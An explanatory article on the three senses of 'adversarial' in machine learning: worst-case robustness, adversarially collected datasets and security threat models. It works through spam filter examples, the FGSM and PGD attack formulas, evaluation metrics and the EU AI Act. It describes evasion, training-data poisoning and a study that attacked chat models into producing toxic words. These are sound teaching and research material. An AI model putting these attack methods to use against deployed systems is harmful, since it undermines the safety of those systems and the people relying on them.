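# What "adversarial" means in machine learning: worst-case robustness, adversarial data collection and attacks on deployed systems

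## Three meanings of one word and where they came from

Adversarial testing in machine learning measures how a model behaves on inputs chosen to make it fail. Researchers call the person or program that chooses these inputs the *adversary*. It can be a spammer, a paid question writer or a short piece of optimisation code. Researchers also use "adversarial" to describe some training methods and mathematical proofs that don't involve testing a finished model. Two teams can therefore both report that a model is "adversarially robust" after experiments that have almost nothing in common.

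### What an ordinary test measures

Much of this research concerns classifiers, which are programs that assign an input (an email, a photograph, a software file) to one of a fixed set of classes. To build one, engineers usually collect examples labeled with the right answers, and a learning algorithm adjusts the program's internal numbers until its outputs match those answers as closely as possible. They then measure the program's accuracy, which is the share of examples it classifies correctly in a test set that was not used in training. If a spam filter sorts 970 of 1,000 test emails correctly, its accuracy is 97%.

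That figure is an average, and it carries over to next month's mail only if next month's mail resembles the test mail. In *SoK*, a survey of security and privacy in machine learning, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) state the underlying assumption that training data, test data and the inputs a system receives in use all come from the same distribution, meaning the same source with the same mix of cases. They also note that because accuracy estimates the average error over that distribution, a model can score very well and still be wrong on a great many inputs that almost never occur. In the extreme case, a classifier could reach 100% accuracy while misclassifying many inputs that have zero probability of occurring. These errors hardly matter while inputs arrive by chance, but they matter a good deal once somebody deliberately looks for the rare inputs.

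### One spam filter, tested three ways

Suppose a tester wants to put pressure on the filter that scored 97%.

In the **worst-case** sense of "adversarial", the adversary is a search procedure. For example, it might take a spam message that a filter catches and search for the smallest edit that flips the verdict, perhaps one swapped word or a doubled letter. The tester then limits the size of the edit, which is called the *perturbation budget*, and measures the share of test messages the filter still sorts correctly after the worst edit within that limit. This share, called *robust accuracy*, is hard to interpret without knowing the budget.

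The tester could instead let people try messages on the filter and ask them to write ones that it sorts wrongly. Once other people have confirmed the right answers, the messages that the filter got wrong become a test set. In this **dataset** sense of "adversarial", writers can make large changes to an existing message or write a new one from scratch. The filter they tested against fails on the collected messages by construction, so scores on this test set need careful interpretation.

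A third tester imitates a spammer. The spammer wants mail delivered and read, probably does not know the filter's internal numbers, can send some trial messages, and gains nothing from a message too garbled to sell the product. A *threat model* is a statement of the adversary's goal, knowledge, access and limits, and the **security** sense of "adversarial" depends on having one. Testers usually report an *attack success rate*, the share of attempts that succeed or of goals the attacker achieves.

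The same message could appear in all of these tests, but each test measures something different. A filter might withstand every two-word edit and still let through an advertisement placed in a picture. Allowing more word edits would not test for this. Spammers used such pictures from 2005, according to *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli's 2018 history of the field. Filter designers responded with software that reads text in images, and the spammers added random noise to their images to defeat it.

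### The security sense: from cryptography to spam

The idealised adversary comes from cryptography. Cryptographers describe an opponent by how much computing it can do, whether it only listens or also tampers, and whether it adapts as it goes. They treat a claim that a system is secure as meaningful only if it specifies the opponent's powers and the attacks considered. Machine learning researchers knowingly borrowed this approach. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, by Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013, reposted 2017), says that the field had adapted paradigms from security engineering and cryptography.

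Spam made the borrowing urgent. Fawcett (2004), in *"In vivo" spam filtering*, complained that data mining researchers generally treated spam filtering as a static text classification problem, which it is not in practice. In the same year, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) offered a formal alternative in *Adversarial Classification*. They observed that essentially all data mining algorithms assume that the process producing the data is independent of what the data miner does. Spammers had already broken this assumption by inserting innocent words and splitting suspicious ones with stray punctuation. Methods that allow for gradual change in the data did not solve the problem, because they do not let the change depend on the classifier. Whether the change depends on the classifier is a fair test of whether a situation contains an adversary or only data that change over time.

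Dalvi and colleagues modelled filtering as a game. The spammer loses something for each feature of a message that he changes, gains something if the filter passes it, and leaves the message alone if the changes would lose him more than he would gain. They worked out which change gets a message past a naive Bayes filter, a simple type that adds up the evidence from each word separately, at the smallest loss to the spammer. They then designed a filter to account for such changes. In their spam experiments, this adversary-aware filter could greatly outperform the ordinary one. The model assumes that each player knows all of the other's parameters, so the spammer has full knowledge of the filter. In *Adversarial Learning*, published the following year, Lowd and Meek called perfect knowledge unrealistic and studied how an attacker could learn enough about a filter to construct attacks on it.

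*Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) then extended the analysis from spam to learning systems in general. Its taxonomy, one of the earliest, sorts attacks along three axes. On *influence*, a causative attack alters what the system learns by tampering with training data, while an exploratory attack only probes the trained system. On *specificity*, the attacker may care about one particular message or about getting any message through. On *security violation*, an integrity attack gets spam into the inbox, while an availability attack causes so many errors on both spam and legitimate mail that the filter becomes useless. The paper also assumes that the attacker knows which learning algorithm is in use, and calls this standard security practice.

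*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) defined the subject as "the study of effective machine learning techniques against an adversarial opponent" and added privacy violations to the earlier taxonomy. In one of its cases, a simulated attacker targeted SpamBayes, a statistical filter that learns from the user's own mail, by sending messages that contained a very large vocabulary of ordinary words. After retraining on data that included even a small share of these messages, the filter scored everyday words as signs of spam and began to block legitimate mail. The user would then probably switch the filter off, and the spammer's advertisements would get through without being edited. A test that only edits messages and counts how often the filter's verdict changes would miss this attack, because the attacker corrupts the training data before the test begins.

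### The worst-case sense: two routes to one computation

In 2013 two groups published nearly the same calculation for different reasons.

Biggio's group was working on malicious PDF files. As Biggio and Roli recount, Šrndić and Laskov had built a detector and tried to evade it, but their most aggressive strategy worked on only 0.025% of the malicious files they tested. They suspected that the detector was hard to fool because it was nonlinear, meaning that features interact instead of simply adding up. Biggio and his colleagues wondered what would happen if the attack were tailored to the classifier. They used the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input moves the classifier's score fastest. Their procedure follows that direction in repeated steps, and whenever a step goes beyond a maximum distance from the original file, it pulls the altered version back to the limit.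 This attack evaded the detectors easily. Šrndić and Laskov co-authored this work and later used the attack to show that nonlinear detectors of the kind they had trusted were vulnerable too.

In Biggio and colleagues' paper, the maximum distance represents the attacker's effort. For spam, it might be the number of words a spammer can change before the message stops making sense. They also noted that real files impose stricter limits than a distance can express. For instance, an attacker can't feasibly remove content from a malicious PDF and can only add to it.

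In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) were trying to understand what image-recognition networks learn, and had no attacker in mind. Biggio and Roli say that the group looked for the smallest change to a picture that would alter the network's answer and expected it to be visible, such as a different background or a reshaped object. The changes they found were almost imperceptible. Szegedy and colleagues called the altered pictures "adversarial examples", and the term is still used.

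One comparison by Szegedy and colleagues shows how worst-case changes differ from random noise. On handwritten digits, with pixel brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, changes chosen to cause errors reduced a small network's accuracy to 0% with a standard deviation of only about 0.06. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits hardly readable to a person, yet accuracy was still 51%. They describe the damaging inputs as lying in low-probability "pockets", which random sampling around an image rarely finds and average accuracy tends to miss. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) included the worst case in its definition, which refers to small but "intentionally worst-case perturbations", and by then "adversary" meant little more than a procedure for maximising the model's error.

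The two groups optimised slightly different things. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change to a picture that would produce a wrong answer. Biggio and colleagues looked for the most confident wrong answer within a fixed distance, because a defender can stop an attack that barely crosses the decision boundary by moving the boundary slightly. Biggio and Roli even call it a misconception that adversarial examples should be minimal. They are surely right about security, since an attacker has no reason to make a smaller change than the limit allows. But the smallest change that causes an error is a sensible measure of how unstable a network is.

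### The dataset sense: language research after 2017

Imperceptible changes are harder to make in text than in images. Changing a single word can reverse the meaning of a sentence, in which case an answer counted as wrong may be correct. Vorobeychik's 2023 overview, *The Many Faces of Adversarial Machine Learning*, describes attempts to deal with this by measuring the distance between numerical representations of words instead of counting changed words. These methods help, but they still fail to capture the meaning of whole sentences.

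This difficulty probably helps to explain why language researchers began using the word differently. Jia and Liang (2017) applied the phrase "adversarial examples" to reading comprehension, where they added distracting sentences to the passages a model read. Within a few years, other researchers had people write questions against a live model and kept the ones it got wrong (*adversarial data collection*), or used programs to remove items that models answered easily from a dataset (*adversarial filtering*). Having a human reader confirm the right answer serves the same purpose as a tiny perturbation budget for images, which is to make sure that the error is the model's.

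Szegedy and colleagues described their method as close in spirit to *hard-negative mining*, an existing technique in computer vision. Engineers using that technique search the training data for examples that the model gets badly wrong and, without altering them, give them more weight in the next round of training. Szegedy and colleagues also tried feeding adversarial examples back into training. A small digit-reading network trained this way reached a test error below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for a network of the same size with a standard safeguard against overfitting and about 1.3% for one with a stronger safeguard. The test used ordinary digits, so it showed a gain in average accuracy but did not measure robustness to worst-case changes.

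### Shared words, different meanings

After 2013 researchers began to share a vocabulary, often without sharing the ideas behind it. Biggio and Roli object to papers that date the field from 2014, and they apply the new term retroactively, calling the modified spam of 2004 the first adversarial examples against linear classifiers. They have a case, since the lowest-cost change that gets a message past Dalvi's filter and the nearest image that Szegedy's network misclassifies are the same kind of object. Distance is measured in the spammer's costs for the first and in pixel values for the second.

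Some borrowed terms changed meaning. In the taxonomy of Barreno and colleagues, a *targeted* attack is one aimed at particular inputs, such as one company's newsletter. In many later papers, including Vorobeychik's overview, an attack is targeted if it aims at a particular wrong answer, whatever the input. Biggio and Roli call the later meaning "error-specific" to avoid the confusion. *Adversarial training* is more confusing. It normally means a defence in which the model trains on inputs that an adversary produced, but Biggio and Roli note that some authors use "adversarial training examples" for poisoned data, which is a form of attack.

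Readers can't tell from the mathematics alone which meaning is intended. Vorobeychik points to *strategic classification*, the study of people who change their own data to get a better decision. The equations for a student who pays for test preparation to get past an admissions algorithm are nearly the same as those for someone disguising malware, though the student isn't attacking anything. He also finds that security and vision researchers usually measure the size of a change differently, and that this seems to come more from custom than from analysis of threats. A limit on the size of a change is therefore weak evidence that a paper's authors had a real attacker in mind.

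### Adversaries inside training methods and proofs

In several well-known techniques, the adversary is part of a training method or a device in a proof. *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014) trains two networks against each other. A generator produces samples, and a discriminator estimates the probability that a sample is real data. Both improve until, ideally, the discriminator cannot tell the difference. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) uses a similar contest to help a classifier cope with data from a new source. To move a spam filter from office mail to personal mail, engineers would add a component that guesses which of the two a message came from, then reverse the sign of its training signal so that the filter learns features that make the guess as hard as possible. In *adversarial bandits*, a problem in online learning theory, a learner repeatedly picks one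 of several options and sees only the loss from its own pick. Theorists assume almost nothing about how the losses arise and often call the environment the adversary, as *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) explains. A learner's regret is its total loss minus that of the best single option in hindsight. The aim in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) is to make regret grow more slowly than the number of rounds for every possible assignment of losses, which is what "adversary" stands for here. None of these uses describes how anyone tested a model. A domain-adversarial filter may never have been run on a message written to fool it, and a regret bound is a theorem whose truth doesn't depend on running the algorithm on real data.

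## Working out which meaning a claim uses

Nobody can check a claim that a model is "adversarially robust" without knowing what experiment lies behind it. Five questions usually bring that out:

1. Who or what is the adversary?
2. What may it change?
3. What does it know, and does it move before or after the model is fixed?
4. What counts as success?
5. What is the reported number an average of?

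*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) explains that a threat model matters even to researchers with no interest in security, because without one a claimed defence is often either impossible to falsify or trivially easy to falsify. Suppose a developer says only that her spam filter "resists attack". She can dismiss every successful attack as unfair, and a critic who is free to rewrite messages from scratch can probably break any filter she builds.

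### Who or what is the adversary?

In a security paper, the adversary is the attacker and the *target model* is the model the attacker tries to defeat. Some dataset papers reverse this and use "adversary model" for the model that the question writers are trying to fool, presumably because it is their opponent. In such a paper, "we collected examples against a stronger adversary" means that the writers faced a more accurate model, but a security researcher would take it to mean that the attackers were more capable.

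Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, also define adversarial examples by who supplied them. They count any input that an attacker designed to cause a mistake, whether or not it resembles an input that the model handles correctly. They note that much of the literature uses the term more narrowly, for a slightly altered copy of an input the model got right.

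### What may it change?

Worst-case tests usually use a formula to specify what the adversary may do. The tester picks a measure of distance D and a budget ε, and the adversary may replace an input x with any x′ for which D(x, x′) ≤ ε. For images, a common choice is to limit how much any single pixel may change. For data made of yes-or-no features, it often makes more sense to limit how many features may change.

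An attack refutes a robustness claim only if it stays within the limit the claim states. If developers say their model withstands changes of up to 1.5 in straight-line distance, an attack under a different distance measure may reveal something important about the model, but Carlini and colleagues would not say it breaks the defence.

Real attackers rarely work under a distance limit. Gilmer and colleagues sort their options into five sets of rules.

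| Rule | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | An altered copy of a given input that a person can't tell from the original | No compelling case known to the authors in 2018 |
| Content-preserving perturbation | Any altered copy that keeps the content | Cropping an illegal stream of a boxing match to get past copyright detection |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything a person would take for a real input | A disguise that gets a banned visitor past a face-recognition camera while guards look on |
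| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries the required content or function | Spam, which must deliver its advertisement, or malware, which must still work |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that checks its owner's face |

Which rule applies depends partly on who sees the input. Viewers of the pirated boxing match are on the attacker's side and will tolerate an odd frame around the picture, so the attacker doesn't need to hide the change. The guards are trying to stop the attacker who comes in disguise, so the disguise has to look like a real face.

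A defence can withstand attacks under one rule about what the attacker may change and fail under another. In 2018, the best defence for a standard set of handwritten digits was by Madry and colleagues. It was designed for attackers who could change each pixel by up to 0.3, and nobody had broken it within that limit despite many attempts. Gilmer and colleagues instead let the attacker change the background pixels by any amount, but not the digit itself. A person could still read every digit, but the defended model's accuracy fell to 0%.

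### What does it know, and when does it move?

Researchers call a test *white-box* if the adversary knows everything about the model, including its parameters, and *black-box* if the adversary can at most send inputs and see the outputs. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the adversary knows the defence fully, following Kerckhoffs's 1883 rule that a cryptographic system should stay secure even if its design leaks. A defender may still keep a small secret if she can replace it easily and nobody can work it out by querying the system. Random numbers drawn afresh for every input meet both conditions, but a fixed set of numbers added to every output does not, because an attacker can find it by subtracting the output he expected from the output he saw.

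The order of moves matters as much as knowledge. If an adversary commits to a method before seeing the model, the defender can collect inputs made with that method and train on them, which Gilmer and colleagues describe as a significant advantage. An adversary who moves after the model is fixed can tailor every input to it. Some published detectors of altered images could recognise the output of known attacks, but Carlini and Wagner then broke many of them. Gilmer and colleagues suggest that clearer rules about who moves first might have prevented the cycle in which researchers claimed a defence worked and others refuted the claim.

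Timing also separates attacks on a finished model from attacks on its training data, such as the one on SpamBayes. It also affects what a test set measures when it is reused. If people write messages to get past filter A and an engineer later runs them on filter B, the writers adapted to A and knew nothing of B. B's score may be informative, but it does not measure how B would do against someone who had studied it.

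### What counts as success?

An attacker may want any wrong answer or one particular wrong answer. Malware authors usually want only to have their malware classified as harmless, because they gain nothing when a detector flags a harmless program.

Papers also differ on whether an attack counts only if the model classified the original input correctly. Carlini and colleagues note that this requirement is common, but that some papers count any change in the model's answer as a success. Under the looser rule, an edit that turns a wrong answer into a right one could count as a successful attack.

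With chat models, someone first has to define a bad output. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) counted an attack as successful if the model's reply contained a chosen toxic word. They call this definition of toxicity extremely simplistic, but used it because a program can check it. For a model whose replies to the same prompt vary, they suggest counting an attack as successful if the probability of a toxic reply exceeds some threshold. They didn't need a threshold themselves because they set their models to give the same reply to the same prompt every time.

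Comparing results across adversaries can expose a faulty test. An adversary who knows the model's internals can do anything a less informed one can, and an adversary who accepts any wrong answer has an easier task than one who wants a particular answer. Accuracy should therefore be no higher against the stronger adversary. Gilmer and colleagues found papers that reported higher accuracy in that case, a pattern they call "hardness inversion" and treat as a sign of an incomplete evaluation, for example one in which the attack program got stuck partway through its search.

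### What is the number an average of?

Most of the numbers that people describe as adversarial, or compare with adversarial results, measure one of four quantities. In the formulas below, x is a message, y is its correct label, f and g are filters, and **1**[...] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. 𝔼 denotes an average. P is the ordinary flow of mail, Q is the mail that people write when they try to fool f, and A is a set of attack goals, such as getting a particular advertisement delivered.

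| Quantity | Formula | What it averages over |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accuracy | $\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,\mathbf{1}[f(x)=y]$ | Ordinary messages |
| Robust accuracy | $\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,\min_{x':\,D(x,x')\le\varepsilon}\mathbf{1}[f(x')=y]$ | Ordinary messages, each after the worst allowed edit |
| Accuracy on a target model's failures | $\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\left[\mathbf{1}[g(x)=y]\,\mid\,f(x)\neq y\right]$ | Messages written to fool f that f got wrong |
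| Attack success rate within k attempts | $\Pr_{a\sim A}\left[\text{at least one of } k \text{ attempts at } a \text{ succeeds}\right]$ | Attack goals, with k attempts at each |

**Ordinary accuracy.** Take a filter that sorts 9,500 of 10,000 test messages correctly. Its accuracy is 95%.

**Robust accuracy.** Suppose that for 4,500 of those 9,500 messages, at least one allowed edit flips the verdict. The filter still gets 5,000 of the 10,000 messages right after the worst edit, so its robust accuracy is 50%. The 500 messages it first got wrong also count as failures, because the adversary can leave a message unedited. A paper that considers only messages the filter first got right would divide 4,500 by 9,500 and report an attack success rate of 47% for the same experiment. A search can miss harmful edits, so the measured robust accuracy tends to be too high.

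The formula takes the "min" for each message separately, then averages over ordinary messages. Gilmer and colleagues point out that this makes the result an average over the data, not a worst-case guarantee. A robust accuracy of 50% guarantees nothing about any particular message that the tester has not checked.

Some papers instead report the size of the smallest harmful change, as a mean or median over the test inputs. If the median is two word edits, at least half of the messages fail within two edits, so robust accuracy at a budget of two edits is at most 50%. A mean doesn't give this limit, because a few very stable messages can raise it a lot.

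**Accuracy on a target model's failures.** Suppose people write messages to fool the filter and keep 1,000 that it gets wrong. The filter scores 0% on these by construction, and another filter scores 60%. The gap does not show that the other filter is better, because the messages were selected only for the first filter's errors.

**Attack success rate.** Suppose a spammer has a 5% chance of getting his advertisement through on each try. If his tries are independent, his chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

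That figure assumes that the attempts are independent. If the filter always gives the same verdict on the same message and the spammer sends one message ten times, his chance stays at 5%. The figure also assumes that every advertisement has the same chance of getting through. Suppose half of all advertisements have a 10% chance per try and the other half have no chance. The average per try is still 5%, but the average success rate within ten tries is about 33%. Readers therefore need to know how the attempts differed, as well as how many there were.

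A second attack by Gilmer and colleagues on the digit defence shows how quickly repeated attempts can raise an attack's success rate. They drew a line across each image at a random angle, without using the model's internals or training data. The median number of tries before the model made a mistake was six, so the attack success rate within six attempts was at least 50%. The same model had withstood attacks for months under the rules it was built for.

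### Three reasons to run the test

An experiment that supports one conclusion can be nearly useless for another, so it helps to know why someone ran it. In their 2019 paper, Carlini and colleagues distinguish three motives.

A tester who wants to defend a system against attackers needs realistic assumptions about what those attackers want and can do.

A tester may also want to know the worst a system can do in an unpredictable environment, even if nobody will attack it. Random testing often misses rare failures. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure. A targeted search may find one much sooner. If a powerful search finds nothing, the tester has good evidence that the system won't fail by chance either.

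The remaining motive is to measure progress towards human ability. Carlini and colleagues observe that models match or beat people on some tasks, yet an adversary can often reduce the same models' accuracy to random guessing or well below it. They take this to suggest that models and people make decisions in fundamentally different ways, though they add that people under time pressure seem to fall for some adversarial examples too. Most adversarially collected datasets probably serve this purpose, since their builders use questions that people can answer and models can't.

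The philosopher Vandenburgh argues in *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023) that a user doesn't know an output is correct if it could easily have been wrong. Vandenburgh discusses a model that detected Covid-19 from chest X-rays partly by the amount of space above the patient's shoulders, which happened to differ between the two collections of images used in training. Such a model could be right most of the time, but a correct output could easily have been wrong if, for instance, the patient had stood slightly differently. On this view, how easily a correct output could have been wrong matters even when nobody is attacking the model, and ordinary accuracy doesn't measure it.

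An experiment's setting doesn't reliably show its purpose. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues attacked chatbots to make them produce toxic text, as a security test might, but they say they wanted to measure worst-case behaviour and were mostly not concerned with any practical adversary. They therefore accepted any input that worked, including gibberish, so their success rates don't measure how often real users will get toxic replies.

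### The charge that the tests don't fit the motive

In 2018 Gilmer and colleagues accused much of the field of citing security as its motive while running tests that had little to do with security. They reviewed defence papers and inferred a set of rules that applied to well over fifty of them. Under these rules, which they called "toy games", the attacker receives a randomly chosen input, may change it only slightly, and wins if the model gets it wrong. Many of the papers described such changes as a serious danger to commercial systems.

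Their main evidence is that they looked for a real product or service whose attackers would have to make indistinguishable changes, and found no compelling example. The usual illustration was a stop sign altered so that self-driving cars misread it. But an attacker who wants to cause a crash can put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. Signs also blow over in the wind, so a safe car has to cope with missing ones.

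They also propose a simple check called the *test set attack*, in which the attacker changes nothing and hopes that the model will get an ordinary input wrong. Many defences increased the error rate on ordinary inputs, which makes this attack more likely to succeed. For example, a second spam filter might have 70% robust accuracy instead of 50%, but 92% ordinary accuracy instead of 95%. If errors are equally common on spam and legitimate mail, each unedited spam message has an 8% chance of getting through the second filter, compared with 5% for the first. Although the second filter is more robust by the usual measure, a spammer with ten independent tries has about a 57% chance of getting at least one message through it, compared with about 40% for the first.

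Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, disagreed on this point. He argued that for security the number of errors usually matters less than whether attackers can find them easily, repeat them, and reuse them against other models. He also thought that designers should weigh ordinary accuracy against robust accuracy according to the conditions they expect in use. In the example of the two imaginary filters, if a share q of messages comes from attackers who make the worst allowed edit, the second filter gets more messages right overall when 0.92(1 − q) + 0.70q is greater than 0.95(1 − q) + 0.50q, that is, when q exceeds about 13%. The paper reproduces a real comparison of this kind by Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, in which one defended image model was worth using only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time.

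Goodfellow also co-wrote the 2019 advice paper, which accepts part of the criticism. It calls small-change rules "highly limited" and says that a model that passes a test under them may not be robust to realistic attacks, but one that fails will almost certainly also fail under more realistic conditions. The latter claim is most reliable when attackers control the input directly. A change to individual pixels may not survive printing and photographing, so a model that fails the digital test could still resist the same attack on a printed sign.

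The criticism seems right about the papers it covers, which date from 2018 or earlier. But Gilmer and colleagues exempt research on small changes that has other aims, and they praise work such as a spam filter built to withstand the deliberate misspellings spammers were using at the time. A reader can apply their criticism to a newer paper by checking whether the attacker described in its introduction would stay within the limits set in its experiments.

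### What "adversarial" means in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act uses the word in two places that matter to testers.

Article 55 covers providers of general-purpose AI models with *systemic risk*. The European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act* says that the law presumes this risk in models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), a threshold now under review. Article 55, as reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, requires these providers to evaluate their models with state-of-the-art protocols and tools, "including conducting and documenting adversarial testing of the model", to identify and mitigate systemic risks.

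This wording leaves most of the five questions open, since it doesn't identify an adversary or limit what the adversary may change or know. The European Commission's *Recital 114*, an explanatory passage in the Act's preamble, calls for evaluation, particularly before a model first goes on the market, through internal or independent external testing as appropriate. An annex on technical documentation, in the text adopted by the European Union (2024), gives "red teaming" as an example of adversarial testing. Together, these passages suggest the security sense, in which testers try to make a finished model do something dangerous. Robust accuracy on slightly altered images would be an odd way to meet this duty, as would a score on a dataset of hard questions, unless the provider could link it to a systemic risk. Article 55 doesn't set a pass mark or specify which number to report. The Commission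 directs these providers to the Safety and Security chapter of its code of practice for general-purpose AI for more detail.

Article 15 covers high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or built into certain regulated products. The full text, in the European Commission's *Article 15*, identifies the adversary as an unauthorised third party who exploits a system's vulnerabilities to alter its use, outputs or performance. The attack may come before training is finished, through poisoned training data or tampered pre-trained components, or afterwards, through adversarial examples, which the article describes as "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". This is close to the broad definition that Gilmer and colleagues adopted. The article's wording doesn't mention small changes, so a test limited to tiny perturbations would cover only part of it. The article is less clear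 on whether a legitimate user who misuses a system counts as an unauthorised third party.

The Act also uses the word "robustness" differently from researchers. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that machine learning researchers usually distinguish adversarial robustness from natural robustness, which often concerns unintended changes in the data. Article 15 covers errors, faults and feedback loops under robustness, and adversarial examples under cybersecurity. An engineer's report on "adversarial robustness" would therefore mostly be evidence about whether a system meets the cybersecurity requirement. The article requires providers to state their system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but it has no equivalent requirement for robustness. It leaves the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and ways of measuring robustness.

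Articles 15 and 55 apply from different dates. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, with special rules for models already on the market by then, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, did not change the wording of either article but set new dates for the high-risk rules. Article 15 will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2028 to those classed as high-risk through EU product law.

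Under the amendment, the law will also deem a high-risk system to comply with Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if the system falls under the EU's separate cybersecurity regulation for digital products and meets certain conditions there. A buyer who hears that a system complies with Article 15 would still have to ask whether anyone measured its robust accuracy or an attack success rate, and under what rules.

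## Measuring accuracy under worst-case small changes

In a worst-case test, the tester decides which changes to allow, searches for the most damaging allowed change to each test input, checks that the search was strong, and reports the robust accuracy. Most wrong results come from a weak search that the tester didn't check, because a weak search can produce a high robust accuracy even when the model is not robust.

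### Choosing a distance and a budget

A computer stores a picture as a list of numbers, one per pixel for a grey image and three per pixel for a colour one. Testers usually scale these numbers so that 0 is the darkest and 1 the brightest. A change to the picture is also a list of numbers, and testers measure its size in four main ways.

| Measure | What it is | What a small limit allows |
|---|---|---|
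| ℓ∞ | The largest change to any one value | Slight changes to every pixel |
| ℓ₂ | Straight-line distance: the square root of the sum of the squared changes | Large changes to very few pixels, or slight changes to many |
| ℓ₁ | The sum of the sizes of all changes | A fixed total of change, spread in any way |
| ℓ₀ | The number of values changed | Changes of any size to a few pixels |

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gives examples of what an ℓ₂ limit of 1.0 allows. An adversary can change one pixel from black to white, which is 255 brightness steps, or change ten pixels by 80 steps each, 100 pixels by 25 or 1,000 pixels by 8. For ℓ∞, a common limit on small colour photographs is 8/255, which lets the adversary change every pixel by up to eight steps.

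The budget has to be small enough that the right answer stays the same. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, an adversary can turn any picture solid grey, so no model can do better than guessing. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, point to an earlier paper that nevertheless reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7. A sensible budget also depends on the pictures. Carlini and colleagues note that people can often still read handwritten digits after noise of 0.3, but that noise of 0.2 makes most pictures unrecognisable in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes.

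### Why many tiny changes add up

The simplest case is a linear classifier. Suppose it multiplies each of 1,000 pixel values by a weight, adds the results, and outputs "cat" if the total is above zero and "dog" if below. Every weight is either +0.02 or −0.02. One photograph of a cat scores 0.5, and the adversary may change each pixel by up to 8/255, or about 0.031.

The adversary lowers the score most by darkening every pixel with a positive weight and brightening every pixel with a negative one. Each change lowers the score by 0.031 × 0.02, or about 0.00063. Over 1,000 pixels that comes to 0.63, so the score falls from 0.5 to −0.13 and the classifier labels the image "dog". This assumes that no pixel is already too close to black or white to move. A budget of 7/255 would also change the label, but 6/255 would not.

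Now suppose every pixel changes by the same 8/255, but up or down at random. Most of the effects cancel, and the total shift is typically about 0.00063 × √1,000, or 0.02. Flipping the label would require a shift about 25 times as large, which a random change will practically never produce.

If the budget is ε, the average size of a weight is m and there are n pixels, the worst change shifts the score by εmn. With equal-sized weights, a random change typically shifts it by only εm√n, so the gap between the worst case and the typical case grows with the number of pixels. Goodfellow and colleagues based their 2014 explanation of adversarial examples on this arithmetic. They tested it on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. The worst change within a budget of 0.25 raised the error rate to 99%.

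### Searching with gradients

A neural network has no single weight for each pixel, but near any given picture the gradient does a similar job. It lists how fast the model's *loss*, a measure of how wrong its answer is, rises as each pixel gets brighter. Goodfellow and colleagues turned this into a one-step attack, the *fast gradient sign method*:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

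Here x is the picture, y its correct label, θ the model's parameters and L the loss. The sign function discards the size of each gradient entry, so every pixel moves by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss. With a budget of 0.25, this single step made one digit-reading network misclassify 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

Goodfellow and colleagues took the success of a method that needs so little computation as evidence that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports measurements that count against this explanation. It examined networks whose output is linear within separate regions of the input space. If the explanation were right, a picture and its altered copy would lie in the same region, but they lay in different ones, and the networks were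 significantly less linear in the direction of the attack than in random directions. The method still works, but the slope measured at the original picture can poorly predict the effect of the largest allowed change.

*Projected gradient descent*, usually shortened to PGD, deals with this by taking many small steps and measuring the slope again after each one:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

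The step size is α, and Π moves the result back to the nearest allowed picture whenever a step goes too far. For example, with a budget of 8 and a step size of 2, a pixel with a brightness of 100 goes to 102, 104, 106 and 108 if the gradient keeps pointing upwards, and Π then holds it there. If the gradient reverses, the pixel can come back down. The one-step method doesn't allow this because it is the special case with a single full-sized step from the original picture. Testers often start from a random point within the budget and repeat the search from several such points. Biggio's group had used essentially this procedure on PDF files in 2013.

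The extra steps can lower measured accuracy. Mądry and colleagues tested one defended network on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. It classified 87.3% of unaltered pictures correctly, 56.1% after the one-step attack, 50.0% after seven steps of PGD and 45.8% after twenty. Only the attack changed, so a paper that used just the one-step attack would have overstated the network's robust accuracy by at least ten percentage points.

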